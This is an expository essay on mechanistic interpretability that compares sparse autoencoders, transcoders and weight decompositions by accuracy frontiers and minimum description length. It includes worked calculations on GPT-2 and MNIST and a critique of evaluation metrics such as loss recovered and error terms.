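# Comparing rival decompositions of a neural network by accuracy and description length

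## What it means to compare two explanations of a network

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network computes its outputs. Researchers usually start by splitting the network into parts small enough to study one at a time. They have several ways to do this, and the parts produced by different methods do not correspond to each other, so two groups can publish explanations of the same network that share no vocabulary. Researchers can still compare the two explanations by measuring how much of the network's behavior each one reproduces and how many bits it takes to write down.

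### Weights, activations and units

A network has two kinds of numbers, weights and activations. Training sets the weights, or parameters, which then stay fixed. The network computes its activations anew for each input, layer by layer. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) say that activations represent information, and that weights read it, transform it and write the result into later activations.

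In a transformer, the usual kind of language model, text enters as tokens (words or pieces of words). Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between positions in the text, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately. The MLP multiplies its input by one weight matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each of the resulting numbers, and multiplies the results by a second matrix. Each output of the nonlinear function is the activation of one neuron.

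Neurons are the obvious parts to start from, but many are polysemantic, meaning that each responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation, given in the review *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), is the superposition hypothesis that a network can represent more features than it has dimensions as long as each feature is rarely active. The features then have to share neurons. Researchers use several methods to look for better units.

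A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each dictionary entry is a latent, and most latents are zero on any input.

A transcoder uses the same kind of dictionary to predict a layer's output from its input, so it can replace the layer. Each latent writes to one layer in a per-layer transcoder but can write to several in a cross-layer transcoder.

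Weight decompositions split the weights themselves. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, describe the aim as a sum of sparsely used vectors in parameter space. These vectors, the parameter components, add up to the original weights, and the network should need only a few of them on any one input. In practice the pieces are mostly subcomponents, each a rank-one part of a single matrix, which reads along one direction and writes along another. A matrix admits many such splits, as Cao and colleagues point out, so every method has to add further demands to pick one. (They also show that one can recast a transcoder as a special case of weight decomposition, so the border between the families is less sharp than the names suggest.)

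The case against neurons has weakened. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) searched Llama 3.1 8B for the smallest set of units that preserves its choice between verb forms such as "is" and "are" after a given subject, with every other unit held at its average value. Earlier work had compared SAEs with the MLP's output, after the second matrix. When Arora and colleagues instead used the neurons themselves, before that matrix, the sets shrank about a hundredfold. With a better method of picking units, about 200 neurons gave near-perfect results, comparable to SAE latents. The test used template sentences and covered one rule of grammar, so it is weak evidence about neurons in general, but they remain a candidate. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) extends the search to groups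 of neurons that support recurring behaviors.

### Scores without a common unit

Each method has its own measure of simplicity, usually L0, the average number of units active on one input position. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, decomposed the weights of a four-layer language model and needed 205 subcomponents per position on average. We can't tell from the counts alone whether a set of transcoders with 150 active latents would be a simpler account, because the 205 include subcomponents from attention layers, which those transcoders don't cover. The units also differ. A cross-layer latent writes to several layers, while a subcomponent belongs to one matrix, and each MLP has two. A subcomponent also contains more parameters than a per-layer latent. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that there is no straightforward like-for-like comparison,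 and they plot their results under three ways of counting.

Scores for how understandable the units are do not help much either. In a common procedure, a language model reads text on which a latent is active and writes a short description of it, and a further test checks whether the description predicts where the latent fires. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran such a test on SAEs for the Pythia language models, which range from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and again on SAEs for copies of those models with random weights. In many settings the scores came out similar. A random network has learned nothing, so whatever the descriptions captured, it was not learned computation. (The gap was wider in the smaller models. And latents from the random networks tended to respond to one or a few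 particular tokens, a difference that the average scores hid.)

The difficulty goes beyond SAEs. A pipeline built on latents can only describe latents. If the network's computation does not divide along latents, the pipeline still produces a list of described latents with a respectable average score, and nothing in the list shows that latents are the wrong units. Detecting this requires a second set of units and a measure that does not depend on either set.

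### Description length

The minimum description length (MDL) principle provides a way to compare explanations. Jorma Rissanen introduced it in 1978, ten years after Wallace and Boulton began work on the closely related minimum message length principle. *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (2019) defines the best explanation of a set of data as the one that gives the shortest description of the data. The idea is that any regularity in data allows a shorter description, so the amount of compression measures how much regularity someone has found.

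Suppose an explanation must report which one of four units is active at each position in a text. Unit A is active half the time, B a quarter of the time, C and D an eighth each. A plain code spends two bits on every report. A better one uses these codewords:

| Unit | Frequency | Codeword | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 1/4 | 10 | 2 |
| C | 1/8 | 110 | 3 |
| D | 1/8 | 111 | 3 |

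No codeword is the beginning of another, so the receiver can cut the stream of bits in the right places. The average length is ½·1 + ¼·2 + ⅛·3 + ⅛·3 = 1.75 bits. The frequent event gets the short codeword because the saving recurs every time the event does, and the ideal length for an event of probability *p* is log₂(1/*p*). The average of these ideal lengths is the entropy:

H = Σ *p* log₂(1/*p*)

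Claude Shannon proved in 1948 that no code for independent events can average fewer bits than this without losing information.

The receiver also needs the codebook. Stating the four codeword lengths, at two bits each, costs 8 bits (sender and receiver can agree beforehand on how to build codewords from lengths). The whole message is then a two-part code, with total length

L(H) + L(D|H)

where this H stands for the hypothesis, here the codebook, and D for the data encoded with its help. For 1,000 positions the total is 8 + 1,750 = 1,758 bits, against 2,000 for the plain code. For 32 positions the two codes tie, and below that the codebook costs more than it saves. This is how MDL guards against overfitting: an elaborate hypothesis has to pay for itself on the data at hand.

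Three sequences from Grünwald's *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* show how a code can mislead when it can't express the pattern in the data. Each is 10,000 bits long. One repeats 0001 throughout, one comes from tosses of a fair coin, and one is random but has four times as many 0s as 1s. A code that can exploit only the frequencies of 0 and 1 needs about 7,200 bits for the uneven random sequence and about 8,100 for the repeating one, plus about 14 in each case to state the count. This makes the perfectly regular sequence look more disordered than the random one. A code that allows small computer programs can describe the repeating sequence in one line of 43 characters, or 344 bits at eight bits per character. Comparing the two codes' lengths in bits reveals the mistake, which the frequency code's output alone would not.

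Grünwald stresses that MDL makes sense whether or not any of the candidate hypotheses is true. This is its main appeal for network decompositions, since nobody knows what the right units of a language model are, or whether there are any. But he also warns that a hypothesis can be long under one code and short under another, so a careless choice of code makes the procedure arbitrary. Refined versions of MDL remove this arbitrariness for some families of statistical models.

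### Allowing for error

The codes so far reproduce the data exactly, but explanations of networks are never exact, and allowing some error can make a description much shorter. No code can be expected to compress the 10,000 coin tosses if every bit must be right. If the receiver accepts errors in 1% of the bits, about 9,200 bits are enough. At 11%, about 5,000 are enough, and at 50% the sender can send nothing, because the receiver can do as well by guessing. Shannon's rate-distortion function R(D) gives the fewest bits per symbol that keep the average error within D. For a fair coin it is 1 − H(D), where H(D) is the entropy of an event of probability D. The length of a description is therefore a curve, with one value for each amount of error allowed.

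*Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) cites rate-distortion theory as an inspiration and applies the idea to SAEs. It sets a tolerance ε, the largest acceptable loss of accuracy, and defines the minimal description length as the length of the shortest SAE explanation whose loss stays below ε. The loss can be the error in reconstructing the activations, or cross-entropy degradation, which is the rise in the language model's prediction loss when the reconstructed activations replace the real ones.

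The frontier for one kind of decomposition is the measured curve of the best accuracy reached at each description length. It is based on the best explanations that anyone has managed to train, whereas Shannon's curve is a limit over all possible codes. Shannon also assumes that the receiver already has the codebook, but a two-part code includes the codebook in the description length.

Here are three invented frontiers. The entries are cross-entropy degradation, so lower is better.

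| Bits per position | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| 400 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 800 | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| 1,600 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.19 |

A and B do not cross. A has the lower loss in every row, so it dominates B, although dominance only requires A to be at least as good at every length and better at some. This means we can compare them without agreeing on how to weigh accuracy against length. For any positive weight β per bit, A's lowest total of loss plus β times length is never higher than B's.

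The frontiers of A and C cross somewhere between 400 and 800 bits. With a tolerance of 0.45, C needs 200 bits and A needs 400, but with a tolerance of 0.20, C needs 1,600 and A needs 800. Which is better therefore depends on what the explanation is for. Even when one decomposition dominates another, the result holds only over the lengths measured, and a good kind of decomposition can have a bad frontier if the example tested was badly trained.

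### Where the idea came from

Plots of this sort are older than SAEs. Researchers began extracting logical rules from neural networks in the late 1980s. The review *Rule-Extraction Methods From Feedforward Neural Networks* (2023) lists accuracy, fidelity and comprehensibility among the standards for judging these rules. Comprehensibility is measured by the number and length of the rules.

Odense and d'Avila Garcez (2020), in *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks*, drew the whole curve. Their rules have the form "this neuron is on if at least M of these N conditions hold". They scored each rule R by

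L(R) = E(R) + βC(R)

where E is the average disagreement between rule and network over a set of inputs. C is the logarithm of the rule's length when written out in plain logic, scaled to run from 0 to 1, and they liken it to Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. Raising β forces shorter rules, so a sweep over β traces error against complexity.

They did this for three networks that recognize handwritten digits, with similar layouts but different activation functions or training, and found both patterns. In the second layer, rules from a network trained as an autoencoder had lower error than rules from a ReLU network at every level of complexity. The autoencoder's curve crossed that of a tanh network. The autoencoder's rules were more accurate at medium complexity (6.1% error at complexity 0.144, against 6.6% at 0.18), but the tanh network's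 were more accurate among very short rules (8.4% at 0.048, against 9.6% at 0.053).

The curves also showed that logical rules were poorly suited to describing many hidden neurons, for which no rule of any length was accurate enough. Odense and d'Avila Garcez concluded that rule extraction may be impossible as a general way to explain a network's internal logic. In the final layer, by contrast, cutting the complexity from 0.70 to 0.06 lowered accuracy only from 99.6% to 98.7%. But their study used only logical rules to compare several networks. Ranking decompositions requires comparing different kinds of description of the same network, and a formula for the length of a logical rule can't measure the length of a dictionary of latents.

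Description length entered interpretability through work on SAEs. Ayonrinde and colleagues cite a 2023 note by Bricken and colleagues, who found "bounces" in entropy at the dictionary sizes that matched the correct number of features in synthetic data. Ayonrinde and colleagues treat an SAE as a two-part message, made up of the latents' values and the decoder that turns them back into activations. They did this partly because they were dissatisfied with sparsity as a stand-in for interpretability. Pushing L0 low enough produces one latent per datapoint, a lookup table that explains nothing. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* raises the same worry and suggests that description length may be a better target. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) defines a "compositional description length", which is the length needed to describe how a model is put together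 plus the length needed to interpret its components, and proves that this sum is an upper bound on the length of the shortest explanation.

These lengths are for descriptions of different things. An SAE's message describes activations. Bushnaq and colleagues look for a short description of the weights that matter on each input, which they call a proxy for their final goal, a short description of the computation itself. They regard finding a principled, general measure of how simple a piece of computation is as an open problem.

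## Measuring how much behavior an explanation reproduces

Accuracy is easier than description length to compare across decompositions. Researchers can replace part of the network with an explanation, whatever units it uses, and compare the outputs with and without the replacement. The accuracy score depends on which quantity they compare, how they insert the explanation, what scale they use and which inputs they run.

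### What has to match

The simplest measure is the mean squared error (MSE) between the network's real activations and the reconstructed ones. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour et al., 2024) divides this by the error from always predicting the average activation, so 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than predicting the average. Among its SAEs of different sizes with the same L0, those with lower MSE also had lower prediction loss, in a regular relationship. But that relationship depended on the SAE's design. At the same MSE, SAEs that keep only the *k* largest latents gave a lower loss than other kinds.

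MSE is even less useful for comparing different kinds of decomposition, because SAEs and transcoders have different targets, and a set of weight components has no particular target activation. Bushnaq and colleagues do not normally train their subcomponents to match hidden activations. They argue that a perfect match would include interference between features in superposition, which is irrelevant to the network's performance.

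The network's output is the same object for every decomposition. In a language model it is a probability for each possible next token. KL divergence compares the network's probabilities *p* with the probabilities *q* that result when the explanation is in place:

KL(*p*‖*q*) = Σ *p* ln(*p*/*q*)

KL divergence is zero only if the explanation and the network give every token the same probability. CE degradation uses only the token that actually comes next in the text. It is the loss with the explanation, −ln *q*, minus the network's loss, −ln *p*, where *q* and *p* are the probabilities they give that token. Suppose the network gives "tea" 60%, "coffee" 30% and "milk" 10%, and the explanation swaps the last two. If the text continues with "tea", the CE degradation is zero, but the KL divergence is 0.2 ln 3 ≈ 0.22 nats. (A nat is the unit for natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits.) CE degradation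 can be negative if an explanation happens to correct the network's mistakes. Such an explanation has failed to reproduce the network, so its KL divergence is still positive. Over a lot of text, the two averages coincide if the network's probabilities match the true frequencies, so they should be fairly close for a good language model.

Neither average guarantees anything about a particular task. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (Deshpande, 2026) gives a minimal example in which two SAEs have the same MSE but differ on a task. Two inputs have the activations (*a*, 0) and (0, *a*). One SAE reconstructs them as (*a*+δ, 0) and (0, *a*), and the other as (*a*, 0) and (0, *a*+δ). Both use one latent per input and have a squared error of δ². The task is to recover some variable from the activations with a linear predictor, called a readout. If the variable depends on the second coordinate,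 the first SAE preserves it exactly and the second distorts it. The reverse is true if it depends on the first coordinate.

Deshpande then trained three pairs of SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 small. One SAE in each pair minimized mean squared error (MSE) alone, and the other also had a penalty for distorting readouts. The penalty cut the average distortion by 10.6 to 11.4%, with MSE and sparsity practically unchanged. It also lowered KL divergence on ordinary web text by 1 to 2.6%. But in all three pairs, the SAE with the penalty was 0.9 to 2.4 percentage points less accurate on indirect object identification (IOI), a standard test in which the model has to continue a sentence such as "Anna and Tom went to the park, and Tom gave the ball to" with the right name. Which kind of SAE looks better therefore depends on the measure. These differences are small and come from one layer of one small model,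 but small differences can matter when two frontiers lie close together.

### How the explanation goes in

A transformer's layers communicate through the residual stream, a running sum to which every attention block and MLP adds its output. An error in one layer therefore reaches all the later ones. Bushnaq and colleagues distinguish three ways of replacing MLPs, which treat these errors differently:

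1. In single-layer replacement, the original network runs up to one MLP. The explanation computes that MLP's output, and the rest of the network runs as usual. The experimenter repeats this for each layer and averages the losses.
2. In clean-input replacement, the original network first runs in full, and the experimenter saves the input to each MLP. The explanation computes every MLP's output from these saved inputs, and the outputs then take the place of the real ones. Errors add up in the residual stream, but no part of the explanation has to read them.
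3. In error-propagating replacement, each layer's replacement reads the residual stream as the earlier replacements have left it, errors included.

An exact copy of every MLP would give the same loss under all three protocols, but real explanations give different losses. Bushnaq and colleagues trained per-layer transcoders for their four-layer model, one layer at a time. Replacing one MLP with its transcoder raised the loss by 0.13 to 0.19 nats, and replacing all four raised it by 0.56 to 0.99 nats. The choice of protocol can also change which method ranks higher.

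Error-propagating replacement fits a comparison by description length best, because the other two need activations from the original network, which someone with only the explanation would not have. But if researchers train the replacements for all layers together, the later ones can learn to cancel the errors of the earlier ones, so the whole matches the output even though the individual layers do not match their MLPs. Running the same transcoders on clean inputs reveals the mismatch.

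Many studies of circuits, the sets of units that produce a particular behavior, also keep an error term. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, write each activation as

x = x̂ + ε

where x̂ is the SAE's reconstruction and ε is whatever the SAE missed. They leave ε in the network as a unit of its own, alongside the latents. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) follows the same practice. It is a reasonable way to find out which latents matter to a behavior, since the rest of the network then receives its usual activations. As a measure of accuracy it is useless, because x̂ + ε equals x whatever the SAE does. An SAE that always outputs zero would have ε = x and would reproduce the network perfectly with no latents at all.

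Much of an explanation's measured performance can come from its error terms. For subject–verb agreement in a 70-million-parameter model, Marks and colleagues found that fewer than 100 latents and error terms accounted for most of the model's performance, while about 1,500 neurons accounted for half. They warn that the comparison is unfair because an error term is a whole vector and a neuron is a single number. Removing the error terms from the residual stream severely disrupted the model and limited the performance that any number of latents could reach. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) splits the errors into a part that a linear function of the activation can predict and a remainder, and finds that both contribute to the loss roughly in proportion to their size.

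In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) report accuracy with and without error terms. They replaced the MLPs of an 18-layer model with cross-layer transcoders, under the error-propagating protocol. Without error terms, the resulting model agreed with the original on the most likely next token for 50% of test prompts, which excluded prompts that the original got wrong or that were very easy for it. With error terms, and with attention patterns held fixed, the match is exact on every prompt. To measure how much of the exact match comes from the latents, they trace the influences on the output backward and calculate the share that starts from the input tokens rather than the error terms. In one example, this share was 0.61 for cross-layer transcoders and 0.37 for per-layer transcoders with the same total number of latents.

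A fair comparison can either leave out the error terms, as *DifFRACT* (2026) does when it replaces 32 MLPs of an image generator with transcoders, or keep them and count their bits in the description length. Counting them makes the description much longer, because ε has as many entries at each position as the activation.

### What scale to use

If an SAE raises a model's loss from 3.0 to 3.2 nats, it is hard to say whether that is a lot. The usual answer is to report loss recovered, which *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) defines as

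loss recovered = 1 − (CE_SAE − CE_clean) / (CE_zero − CE_clean)

The three losses come from three runs on the same text, which in *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) consists of 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens. CE_clean is the loss of the unmodified model, CE_SAE is the loss when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the original activations, and CE_zero is the loss when zeros replace them. An SAE that always outputs zero scores 0%, and one that reconstructs the activations perfectly scores 100%.

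The zero baseline inflates this score. The residual stream at any layer carries nearly everything the network has computed so far, so zeroing it ruins the predictions and makes even a poor reconstruction look good by comparison. If CE_zero is 12, the SAE with a loss of 3.2 scores 1 − 0.2/9 = 97.8%. An SAE with a loss of 3.5 adds two and a half times as much loss and still scores 94.4%. Zeroing a single MLP usually does much less harm. If it gave a loss of 3.4, an explanation of that MLP with the same loss of 3.2 would score only 50%.

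SAEs are also hard to tell apart when they all score high. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), SAEs for the model Gemma-2-2B recover 99.5% of the loss after training on 5 million tokens and 99.7% after 500 million. These SAEs have 1,700 to 1,900 latents active at once, which makes good reconstruction easier. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), SAEs with their encoder or decoder frozen at random values do only modestly worse on CE and KL than fully trained ones.

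None of this affects the ranking of two explanations of the same part of the same network, because they share a baseline. It can affect the ranking if the baselines differ, as when one researcher zeroes the residual stream and another zeroes an MLP. Plain CE degradation avoids this problem.

Scores for circuits often have a similar form, but use average activations instead of zeros and task performance instead of the loss. These scores can exceed 100%. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) reports 149% for one IOI circuit, which favored the right name more strongly than the full model does. This is also a failure to reproduce the model, even though the score looks very good.

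Gao and colleagues proposed a more informative scale. They estimate how much compute it would take to train a language model as good as the one with the SAE in place, as a share of the original model's training compute. Their largest SAE, with 16 million latents, replaced the activations at one layer of GPT-4. It recovered 98.2% of the loss by the zero-ablation formula, but the resulting model was only as good as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

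Bushnaq and colleagues call this measure pretraining compute recovered and find it from the point on the target network's training curve where the loss was the same. The table gives their results for all 24 weight matrices they decomposed. Causal importance measures, from 0 to 1, how much a subcomponent is needed on a given input. The loss-recovered column is calculated from their losses, with uniform guessing among the model's 50,277 tokens (ln 50,277 ≈ 10.8 nats) as a stand-in for the zero baseline.

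| Subcomponents in use | CE loss | CE degradation | Loss recovered | Compute recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 2.71 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| All | 2.72 | 0.01 | 99.9% | 82.4% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 0.13 | 98.4% | 26.9% |
| Causal importance above 0 | 2.94 | 0.23 | 97.2% | 11.8% |
| Causal importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 0.24 | 97.0% | 11.3% |
| Each scaled by its causal importance | 2.99 | 0.28 | 96.5% | 9.4% |
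| Causal importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 0.31 | 96.2% | 8.0% |

Even with every subcomponent on, the loss is slightly above 2.71, because the subcomponents do not quite add up to the original weights. The leftover weights are the counterpart of an SAE's error term, and these figures exclude them. Under random masks, each subcomponent keeps a random fraction of its strength, somewhere between its causal importance and 1, so many unneeded ones stay partly on. (Masks that an optimizer picks to do damage can give far worse results.)

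A plot of accuracy against length must pair each count of subcomponents with the loss measured using those subcomponents. The 205 active subcomponents per position are those with a causal importance above 0, and the loss using them is 2.94. Reaching the loss of 2.72 requires all of the roughly 10,000 subcomponents that the decomposition ever uses.

Compute recovered distinguishes explanations that score almost the same on loss recovered. From random masks to the strictest threshold, loss recovered falls by about two points, while compute recovered falls from 27% to 8%. Loss falls slowly late in training, so the last 0.01 nats took almost 18% of the compute. The measure therefore depends on the training run. The same increase in loss would reduce compute recovered more for a network trained far into the flat part of its loss curve.

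Bushnaq and colleagues compare their 8 to 27% with the 10% for GPT-4 and note that they replaced the whole model rather than just one layer. They caution that the comparison assumes the two networks were similarly close to the best use of their training compute. Their model is also a tiny fraction of GPT-4's size, with 67 million parameters. The definitions differ a little too. A network partway through a long training run usually has a higher loss than one whose full schedule fits the smaller budget, so reading from the curve probably gives higher percentages. The GPT-4 figure dates from 2024 and is mainly of historical interest.

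### Which inputs to test

An average over ordinary text weights each kind of input by how common it is, so rare behavior hardly affects the score. Zhang and colleagues studied one kind of rare behavior, the mistakes GPT-2 small makes on IOI. They tested a circuit earlier researchers had worked out by hand and three kinds of circuit found by automatic searches, replacing everything outside each circuit with average activations. The circuits gave the same answer as the model on 97.3 to 99.5% of the prompts the model got right, but on only 11.4 to 41.7% of those it got wrong.

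In one test set, the model made 225 mistakes on 26,000 prompts. A circuit could reproduce none of them and still lose less than one percentage point of overall agreement. Zhang and colleagues then added 63 nodes to the handmade circuit, each an attention head at a particular position in the sentence. Agreement on the mistakes rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, but agreement on the other prompts fell by 0.41 points, so overall agreement rose by only about 0.1 points. The longer circuit might well score worse on a measure that weighs average agreement against length, although it reproduces the mistakes far better.

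The rarity of mistakes only partly explains why circuits reproduce them less well than right answers. On a set of multiple-choice science questions, Gemma-2 got 38% of the examples used to find the circuit wrong, yet a small circuit reproduced 80.3% of its right answers and only 54.4% of its wrong ones. Many mistakes are also near-ties, which a small disturbance can flip. When Zhang and colleagues compared mistakes with right answers that were equally close to a tie, several of the gaps on science questions shrank, but the gaps on IOI remained.

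Test inputs can also differ from the data used to build the explanation. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, trained small transformers to close nested brackets of 20 types. They then simplified the vectors that determine where the second layer attends, keeping only their main directions in a sample of training data. With four directions, the simplified model made almost the same predictions as the original on new sequences with familiar bracket patterns. On unfamiliar patterns, the original was still nearly always right, but the simplified model deviated from it considerably. Another simplification, which forces the layer to attend to exactly one position, did slightly better than the original on sequences with deeper nesting than in training. So a frontier measured on familiar inputs may not hold on others,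 where a simplified model can do worse or better than the original.

The same problem affects SAEs. In *Line of Sight* (2025), SAEs for a model that handles both images and text were competitive with SAEs for text-only models on loss recovered on held-out data. But the model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about images dropped to near chance when SAE reconstructions replaced the activations at every position, probably because the SAEs were trained mostly on image captions and simple instructions. Ameisen and colleagues studied a case where Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, refused a malware request written in scrambled spelling. Almost all the units at the scrambled words were error terms. With those terms in place, the output matched the original model's exactly, but the researchers could not trace where the refusal came from.

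## Counting the bits in a dictionary of activations

The usual way of measuring an SAE's description length comes from Ayonrinde and colleagues, who proposed in October 2024 choosing among SAEs by description length instead of L0. They called the approach MDL-SAEs.

### What the message contains

In an SAE's two-part message, the sender transmits the latents' values for every activation but the decoder, which holds one direction per latent, only once. (The encoder can stay with the sender, because the receiver never has to compute a latent.) For *N* activations, the average cost of each is

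DL = (bits for the decoder) / *N* + (average bits for the latents)

Ayonrinde and colleagues assume that *N* is large enough for the first term to vanish, so they count only the latents. If sender and receiver know how often each latent takes each value, an ideal code spends the entropy of that latent's values on it. The total is then

DL(*z*) = Σ H(*zᵢ*)

with one term for each latent *i*. The values are continuous, so the sender has to round them first, and finer rounding costs more bits.

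This sum is not the shortest possible code. When two latents tend to fire together, a code that describes them jointly needs fewer bits. Ayonrinde and colleagues accept the longer message because they want an explanation that people can read one latent at a time. They call this property independent additivity and write it as

e(*z*₁ + *z*₂ + …) = e(*z*₁) + e(*z*₂) + …

where e is the explanation of whatever stands in the brackets. Their example in words is "the big blue bouncy ball", in which each adjective can be understood without the others. Researchers already treat latents in this way when they look at the texts on which one latent is most active and ignore the rest. If latents had to be understood in combination, a dictionary of 25,000 would have 312 million pairs to study, before anyone got to larger groups. A linear decoder satisfies the condition because it simply adds up directions.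 A powerful nonlinear decoder might compress the activations further, but the meaning of each number could then depend on all the others.

There is also a rougher formula that doesn't require the frequencies:

DL(*z*) ≤ L0 × (*B* + log₂ *D*)

*D* is the number of latents in the dictionary and *B* is the number of bits for one nonzero value. Each active latent needs *B* bits for its value and log₂ *D* bits to identify it. Inactive latents need no bits. Lowering L0, the number of active latents, shortens the message, but keeping the same accuracy with fewer active latents usually requires a larger dictionary, which makes each index longer.

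### Choosing an SAE

The selection procedure has five steps:

1. Set the tolerance ε.
2. Train SAEs with different dictionary sizes and sparsities that stay within the tolerance.
3. Round the latent values more and more coarsely, and stop before the loss exceeds the tolerance.
4. Calculate the entropy of each latent's rounded values and add up the entropies.
5. Choose the SAE with the smallest total.

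Ayonrinde and colleagues tried this on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. They trained the SAEs on the images themselves, so the experiment tests the selection method and not an explanation of a network. They set the tolerance at a mean squared error of 0.0150 on test images. Rounding each nonzero value to about 5 bits changed the error by only about 0.0001.

SAEs with small dictionaries needed many active latents, and most of the description length came from encoding their values. These latents looked like small fragments of digits, or like the dense patterns that principal component analysis produces. SAEs with very large dictionaries had few active latents but needed many bits to specify which ones were active. Their latents looked like whole digits, close to copies of training images, and training had to stop early to prevent overfitting. The description length was shortest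 at intermediate dictionary sizes, where the latents looked like longer pen strokes that several digits could share.

One would hope for this result, since strokes are sensible units for describing digits. But the assumption of unlimited data is weak here, because MNIST has only 60,000 training images. Each image has 784 pixels, so at 5 bits per number, each latent's direction takes 3,920 bits. By this calculation, which is not in the paper, every thousand latents would add about 65 bits per image. Counting these bits would move the minimum toward smaller dictionaries, though it's hard to say how far.

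Rounding all latents equally in the third step is also a choice. A reader of the online version suggested giving some latents fewer bits, since the network might use only whether they are on or off. The reply was that entropy already distinguishes these cases, because a latent with only two values never needs more than one bit. This is true, but if a latent's value varies without affecting the loss, encoding that variation still takes bits. The same reader asked whether the curves of two SAEs might cross, so that which SAE is better would depend on the tolerance. Ayonrinde and colleagues expected them to cross, at least with a fixed precision, but had not tested this rigorously.

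### A worked example from GPT-2

To show that moderate sparsity gives the shortest message, Ayonrinde and colleagues compare three codes for the activations of GPT-2 small, each of which has 768 numbers. The SAE is a public one for layer 8, with an L0 of 65 and 25,000 latents. They take *B* = 7, which is 8-bit precision without the sign, because latent values are never negative. The SAE then costs

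65 × (7 + log₂ 25,000) = 65 × 21.6 ≈ 1,405 bits per token

Sending the activation directly takes 768 × 7 = 5,376 bits. Its entries can be negative, so a fairer count would be 8 bits each, or 6,144 in total. The third code is the sparse extreme, with one dictionary entry for every possible sequence of 128 tokens and only one entry active at a time.

| Code | Active entries | Dictionary size | Bits per token |
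|---|---|---|---|
| Raw activation | 768 numbers | none | 5,376 |
| SAE | 65 | 25,000 | 1,405 |
| One entry per sequence | 1 | 50,257¹²⁸ | 2,006 |

The published figure for the last row, 13,993 bits, is wrong. The index takes 128 × log₂ 50,257 ≈ 1,999 bits and the value takes 7, so the formula gives 7 + 1,999 = 2,006. When a reader could not reproduce the number, Ayonrinde and colleagues explained that they had multiplied 1,999 by 7 instead of adding. They also pointed out that even 1,999 bits is more than the SAE needs. The correction leaves the order of the three codes unchanged but reduces the SAE's advantage over the sparse extreme from a factor of 10 to a factor of 1.4.

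The 1,405 bits are an upper bound. If all 25,000 latents were equally common, each would be active on 0.26% of tokens, and the entropy of the pattern of active latents would be about 652 bits, compared with 950 bits for the indices in the formula. Adding the 455 bits for the values brings the total to about 1,107 bits. Real latents vary a lot in frequency, which lowers the entropy further.

A more serious problem is that the codes differ in accuracy. The SAE explains 93% of the variance, while the other two are meant to be lossless. Ayonrinde and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is somewhat unfair. Under their own procedure, the raw activation would get the same tolerance, and a sender allowed to lose 7% of the variance can round the 768 numbers much more coarsely or leave out some directions.

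The third code also shows why compression alone can't be the goal. Its index identifies the text up to the current token, so it wastefully resends the text at every token. A better code would send GPT-2's weights once and then each token once, at no more than 15.6 bits. The receiver could run the network and recover the activations almost exactly. With about 124 million weights at 8 bits each, the weights would add roughly one bit per token over a billion tokens. This code is more than 80 times shorter than the SAE's, but it leaves the receiver with the same unexplained network. Independent additivity rules it out because its decoder is the network itself, but still allows a lookup table, where only one entry is active at a time and there is nothing to combine.

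### Why the dictionary has to be paid for

A lookup table needs an entry only for each activation that the sender actually has to transmit. For a billion activations, the formula gives

1 × (7 + log₂ 1,000,000,000) ≈ 37 bits per token

The lookup table's message is 38 times shorter than the SAE's, and its reconstruction is as exact as 7-bit numbers allow, so the table is far better if only the latents count. But each entry is a list of 768 numbers that takes 5,376 bits and serves a single token, so the full description length is 5,413 bits per token. That is slightly worse than sending the raw activations, as it should be.

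The SAE's decoder has 25,000 × 768 = 19.2 million numbers. At 7 bits each, they take up about 134 million bits, or 134 bits per token when spread over a million tokens. The table shows the same calculation for three dataset sizes. None of these totals is in the paper.

| Tokens sent | SAE, latents only | SAE with decoder | Lookup table, latents only | Lookup table with entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
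| 10,000 | 1,405 | 14,845 | 20 | 5,396 |
| 1 million | 1,405 | 1,539 | 27 | 5,403 |
| 1 billion | 1,405 | 1,405 | 37 | 5,413 |

For this SAE, counting the bits needed to describe the decoder makes almost no difference at a billion tokens and adds about 10% to the description length at a million. Below about 34,000 tokens, the decoder takes more bits than it saves, so the raw activations have a shorter description. For the lookup table, the dictionary's bits can't be ignored at any dataset size, because the dictionary grows with the data. They also can't be ignored in any comparison where one dictionary is allowed to grow much larger than another.

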